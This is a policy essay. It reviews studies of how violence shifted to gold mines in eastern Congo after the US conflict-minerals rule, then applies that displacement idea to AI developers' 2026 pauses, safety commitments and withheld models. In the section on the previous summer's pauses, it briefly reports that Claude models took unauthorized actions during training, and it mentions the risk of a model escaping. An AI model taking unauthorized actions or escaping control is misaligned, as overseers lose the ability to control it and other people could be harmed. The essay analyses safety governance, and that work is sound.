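### Better records of violence

Violence can appear to increase because observers start to record more of it. This is a serious possibility after 2017, when the Kivu Security Tracker began mapping violence in eastern Congo. It was the only source for 6 percent of the region's violent events in ACLED's data for 2017 and 38 percent for 2018.

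Rockmore and colleagues removed every event that only the tracker had reported, and the gold result stayed about the same. It also held when they ended the analysis in 2016. GAO cites research by the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, who compared ACLED's records with what villagers remembered. The two matched closely for 2008 and 2009, but ACLED seems to have missed some of the violence in 2010 and 2011. If it missed as much elsewhere in the targeted area, the true increase after the law was larger than the studies show.

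Rockmore and colleagues say the tracker is a problem for Baik and colleagues' study, which uses data up to 2019. But if better records made Congolese mining areas look more violent, the study would have understated the improvement. The tracker would have exaggerated the improvement only if it made records better mainly in places without mines.

These counts don't cover everything civilians suffer. Congress also told GAO to report on sexual violence, but the latest national survey of the DRC that GAO could use dates from 2014. Later figures come from clinics and UN investigators and depend on who is able to seek help. Nobody can therefore say whether the law affected sexual violence.

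### Violence that moves and mines that differ

All these studies compare one place with another, which is difficult if armed groups move between them. Parker and Vadheim point out that if the law caused fighting over gold outside the targeted area, the comparison districts would have become more violent too, and the study would understate the harm. The study could also overstate the harm. If a militia left a comparison district to fight for gold in a targeted one, violence would fall in the first and rise in the second, and the study would count the same move twice even though total violence had not changed.

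Militia movement could also make Baik and colleagues' results look better than they should. If a militia leaves a mine to loot distant villages, the mining area becomes safer and the villages more dangerous, which would appear in their results as an improvement near mines. They reduced this problem by counting the squares next to a mine as part of the mining area, but a militia can travel farther than that.

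The Africa-wide estimate is based on large industrial mines and can't easily separate the four conflict minerals from others. Armed groups interfere less with these mines, which usually have their own guards and support from soldiers and police. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the small pits where militias collect most of their taxes, and the separate result for eastern Congo's small-scale mines deserves more weight.

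Lists of small mines can be biased, because surveyors may avoid dangerous places and violence may affect where people dig. Rockmore and colleagues repeated their analysis using only mines that surveyors had visited before 2011. The estimated effect of each gold mine grew, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result.

### Findings that hold across the studies

| Study | Years covered | Effect starts | Around gold mines | Around 3T mines |
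|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | 2010 | More battles | Battles moved away |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | 2010 | More battles, looting and violence against civilians | No increase, and perhaps slightly less looting |
| Bloem | Up to 2016 | 2010 | Conflict may have moved there | Conflict may have moved away |
| Baik and colleagues (eastern Congo) | 2010–2019 | 2014 | Weak evidence of more conflict | Less conflict |
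| GAO and Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | 2010 | More violence | No consistent effect |

Every study found that districts with gold did worse than districts with the 3T, regardless of the starting year and mines it used. We would expect this if armed groups moved to gold because they could still sell it. This is the best evidence of displacement in the conflict minerals record, although the size of the effect remains uncertain.

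No study shows that eastern Congo as a whole became safer than it was before the law. Even the most favourable study measures an improvement relative to other places, starting after the boycott had already caused harm.

The evidence on 3T mines is more encouraging. None of the longer studies links a lasting increase in violence to these mines, and several found some decrease. This fits the official reports of fewer armed groups at mines with tagging programmes. In a 2020 survey cited by GAO, households near such mines also reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, but they did not report feeling more secure.

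Tracing may not fully explain the improvement. One expert told GAO that armed groups also left when industrial companies took over some small mines. Many miners had also moved to the gold fields, so there were fewer people left to rob. Stoop and colleagues note that the risk to each remaining person may not have fallen, even if the number of lootings did.

Nobody has weighed the gains around 3T mines against the losses around gold mines. That would require knowing how many people live near each mine and how badly each attack hurt them, but the studies mostly count violent events or the months in which those events occurred.

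### Why a reporting rule could not end the war

Minerals help pay for the conflict, but most specialists don't think they started it. Stoop and colleagues cite an estimate that only 8 percent of conflicts are over natural resources. Others concern land, local political power or old grievances between communities, and the peace agreements left many of these disputes unresolved. In 2014, 70 academics and other experts argued in an open letter that campaigners against conflict minerals misunderstood the link between minerals and the war.

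The M23 rebels returned in 2021 partly because they believed Congo's government had not carried out the agreement that ended their first rebellion. They wanted amnesties, places in the army and political posts. US officials told GAO that the group would fail without Rwanda's support. Experts attribute that support to Rwanda's rivalry with Uganda as well as to Congo's resources. Coltan from Rubaya has since made M23 richer, but even a perfect boycott of coltan would not have settled any of these disputes.

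Armed groups can also replace lost income. After the law passed, some turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, according to UN investigators cited by Stoop and colleagues. Others tax households and crops or kidnap people for ransom. Experts told GAO they did not expect the reporting rule alone to reduce violence meaningfully.

The 8 percent figure can understate the role of minerals because it counts what people fight about, not how they fund the fighting. A militia in a land dispute may still buy its weapons with money from tin. Baik and colleagues cite an estimate that armed groups earned about $185 million from conflict minerals in 2008, which would be hard to replace with income from charcoal. A law that removed part of that income could have reduced the violence without ending the war, and the studies tested for any reduction.

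The deeper causes of the war therefore explain why the rule did not bring peace, but not why violence spread to the gold mines. It more likely spread because the boycott closed one source of income while leaving a better one open. Stoop and colleagues recommend that future policies address land disputes and other root causes, support mining communities, and anticipate how armed groups will respond.

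## Pauses, withdrawal and displacement in AI

When electronics companies stopped buying tin from eastern Congo, armed groups moved towards gold. Similarly, when a developer holds back a dangerous model, as its safety framework may require, users may find the same help elsewhere.

A developer can also avoid a rule by keeping a product out of a country or refusing to sign a code of practice. This is closer to what the mineral buyers did. Either decision can lead to displacement if users or dangerous capabilities move to a less careful developer.

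### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

Anthropic held back its models in several ways in November 2026. Its chief executive presents these decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as first steps towards the law he wants.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei, the CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

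Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the filters fell short of what more capable models require. The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

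Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment.

These measures deal with different dangers. Delaying a release keeps a model away from criminals, but someone could still steal it, and it could still misbehave inside the company. Limits on internal use reduce the risk of misbehaviour. Only delaying pretraining avoids all three dangers, because the model doesn't exist yet.

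*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This recalls Maciá's finding that investors did not punish companies for admitting to risks in their mineral supply chains. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially because rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend. The company also made sacrifices that are harder to dismiss as publicity. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

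Outsiders can't easily tell how much work a pause stops. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The METR staff working inside Anthropic might also be able to check, if their access covers the company's training schedule.

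The pauses of the previous summer were easier to explain because OpenAI and Anthropic were both reacting to something that had already gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training in some environments after its Claude models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The November delay is a better test of whether a developer will hold back before an accident.

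### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model understates this effect, but only slightly.

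The assumption about research probably explains why 42 days shrink to two or three. Staff can keep improving their methods and running experiments during the delay, perhaps with some of the computing power that pretraining would have used. When the training run starts in January, it can produce a better model than it would have in November.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, because a six-week delay can remove much of a company's lead over a competitor but have little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model.

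The 14-day wait looks more modest but could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it with each new frontier model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 10 percent faster than the last. Researchers who use the old model for an extra 14 days would lose 1.4 days' worth of work, and over ten such waits they would lose about 14 days' worth.

Other researchers have used the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much the waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a stricter measure that would let AI companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make models more capable.

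| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
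| 15 percent cap on computing power from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't confirm one another. Nobody has observed AI automating its own development, so the numbers can't be checked against a past case. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, because a rule that slows research for years should achieve more than delaying a single training run.

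The length of a pause is also an incomplete measure of its value. Anthropic delayed the run to protect the weights and improve alignment, and better security could prevent a theft even if the model arrived only three days later as a result. The delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic's protections are clearly better in January. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if the protections are not good enough, but Anthropic makes that decision itself.

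### Promises that depend on competitors

Nine months earlier, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

According to the policy, which PC Gamer quotes, if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

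Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Its promise to delay applies mainly when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is sensible because a clear leader can pause without being overtaken. But if American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei writes, Anthropic may seldom consider itself far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

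OpenAI's clause allows the company to relax a strict rule. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

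Google DeepMind took a similar position in its February 2025 framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all the relevant companies adopted them. It warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what the others did.

### Whether a competitor's carelessness is a good excuse

The argument for these clauses is strongest in cases of misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will choose whichever capable model refuses least. If a competitor already offers a capable model without safeguards, strict filters on other models may inconvenience honest users and barely slow the attacker. A developer that loses customers to the careless competitor also loses money it could have spent on safety.

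The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If one company's model might escape, a second company running its own model carelessly adds another chance of escape. The same applies to theft, since each badly protected set of weights gives thieves another target. A competitor could therefore give a developer a reason to relax a filter, but not to relax its monitoring or security. OpenAI's requirement to consider the overall risk could support this distinction, but stating it in the clause would be better.

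These clauses could also lower standards across the industry. If most developers' safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and one careless company released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4, every other developer could drop to 5 and still claim to be more protective than the worst. Users would then face several poorly protected models instead of one. OpenAI's rule that it must publicly acknowledge an adjustment would at least make such a drop visible, and OpenAI could refuse to go as low as its conditions allow.

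A developer must also know how good its competitor's safeguards are. Companies publish little about some safeguards, especially those against theft, so a developer that wants to relax its own standards may be too ready to assume the worst about others. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared. Independent audits would help because a developer could then rely on evidence rather than suspicion.

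Trust is a further problem. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Semafor quotes a board member who did not want the company to keep "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the purpose of a commitment is to bind the company when it later wants to break free, which is why Odysseus was tied to the mast.

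The November delay partly supports both sides. Anthropic decided that its alignment and security weren't good enough for the next model and delayed training, much as the old policy would have required. So a developer can pause without a binding promise, even in a close race. But nobody outside the company could have demanded the delay or can now demand that Anthropic extend it. Under the old policy, critics could at least have accused the company of breaking its word.

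### Models kept out of Europe

Some companies have withheld or delayed AI products in the European Union, citing regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its forthcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its main concern was how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data, rather than the AI Act. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. It released them the following spring.

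These cases show that European rules can delay a product, but they provide little evidence about the effect of safety rules. They also differ from the boycott in Congo, where buyers left the place where the harm happened. When a developer leaves the EU to avoid a rule, people elsewhere can still use its model to attack a European hospital's computers. Europeans therefore lose the product but still face most of the danger.

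Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, barred companies based in the EU from building on the multimodal versions but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with them. The EU's minerals rules have a similar gap, since they cover imported tin but not the tin in an imported laptop.

Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice is a milder step, because the company can stay in the market. When Meta refused in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta's refusal doesn't by itself show that its models are less safe, since the AI Act still applies to them. Regulators would have more reason to worry if a developer refused in order to avoid outside tests that its competitors accept.

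### How quickly others could catch up

How long a pause can delay a dangerous capability depends on how far behind the next developer is. Amodei writes, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, so this gap is a rough guide to how soon the capability could become freely available. But some Chinese models aren't open, and a model that lags in most subjects may not lag in the dangerous one.

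Six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of such a lead. If an American developer withheld a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks, an open-weight model might match it within a year, perhaps much sooner. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

A few months can still be valuable if people use them to prepare. Software makers could repair many of the flaws that the withheld model would have found, especially if the developer gave them early access to it. Protection against a new biological weapon would take longer, because a country can't upgrade its hospitals and vaccine factories as quickly as a company can update software.

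Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because of this short lead. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers need to slow down to get through the present period safely.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same lead. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could wait without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

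Lifland's plan requires more than a company can do alone, but it deals with displacement more directly. His argument is convincing if making advanced AI safe will take many years. If better security and another year or two of research would be enough, Amodei's smaller steps look more reasonable. Neither can prove how long it will take.

### Why a model is harder to replace than ore

A smelter that stopped buying Congolese tin could order tin from another country the next day, and the ore it left behind became cheaper for less careful buyers.

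Withholding an AI model usually hinders competitors, because they can't learn from its answers. Unlike minerals that a company stops buying, the model doesn't become available to them at a discount. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower US progress would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to copy through distillation (training one model on another's output) and worse algorithms and models to steal. A withheld model could still be stolen, which is another reason to secure the weights first.

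A competitor that wants to build its own version needs scarce chips, good data and experienced staff. When Anthropic delays a training run, it keeps its chips and most of its researchers. A long pause would be harder to sustain, because customers might go elsewhere and researchers might follow. However, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the July open letter on pacing AI development, so some staff may prefer a company that slows down.

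Amodei relies on a similar effect, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If so, careful behaviour can spread instead of driving business to careless competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example without being in the lead, though with less influence.

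Users can switch models much faster than developers can build new capabilities. If one company's model is unavailable, a programmer or a criminal can move to another company's within minutes. Withholding a model can still prevent misuse if the alternatives can't do the dangerous task. A developer that trails the leaders achieves little by withholding a model, because users probably already have an equivalent. If the leader withholds one, nobody else can offer the same help until a competitor builds a model that can.

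Nobody appears to have measured how many users or researchers moved to other developers during the pauses of 2026. Such a study would be easier than the studies of Congolese tin, because there are few frontier developers and they keep detailed customer records. The main difficulty would be separating the effect of a pause from that of a competitor's new release, since developers now release models so often that the two will usually overlap.
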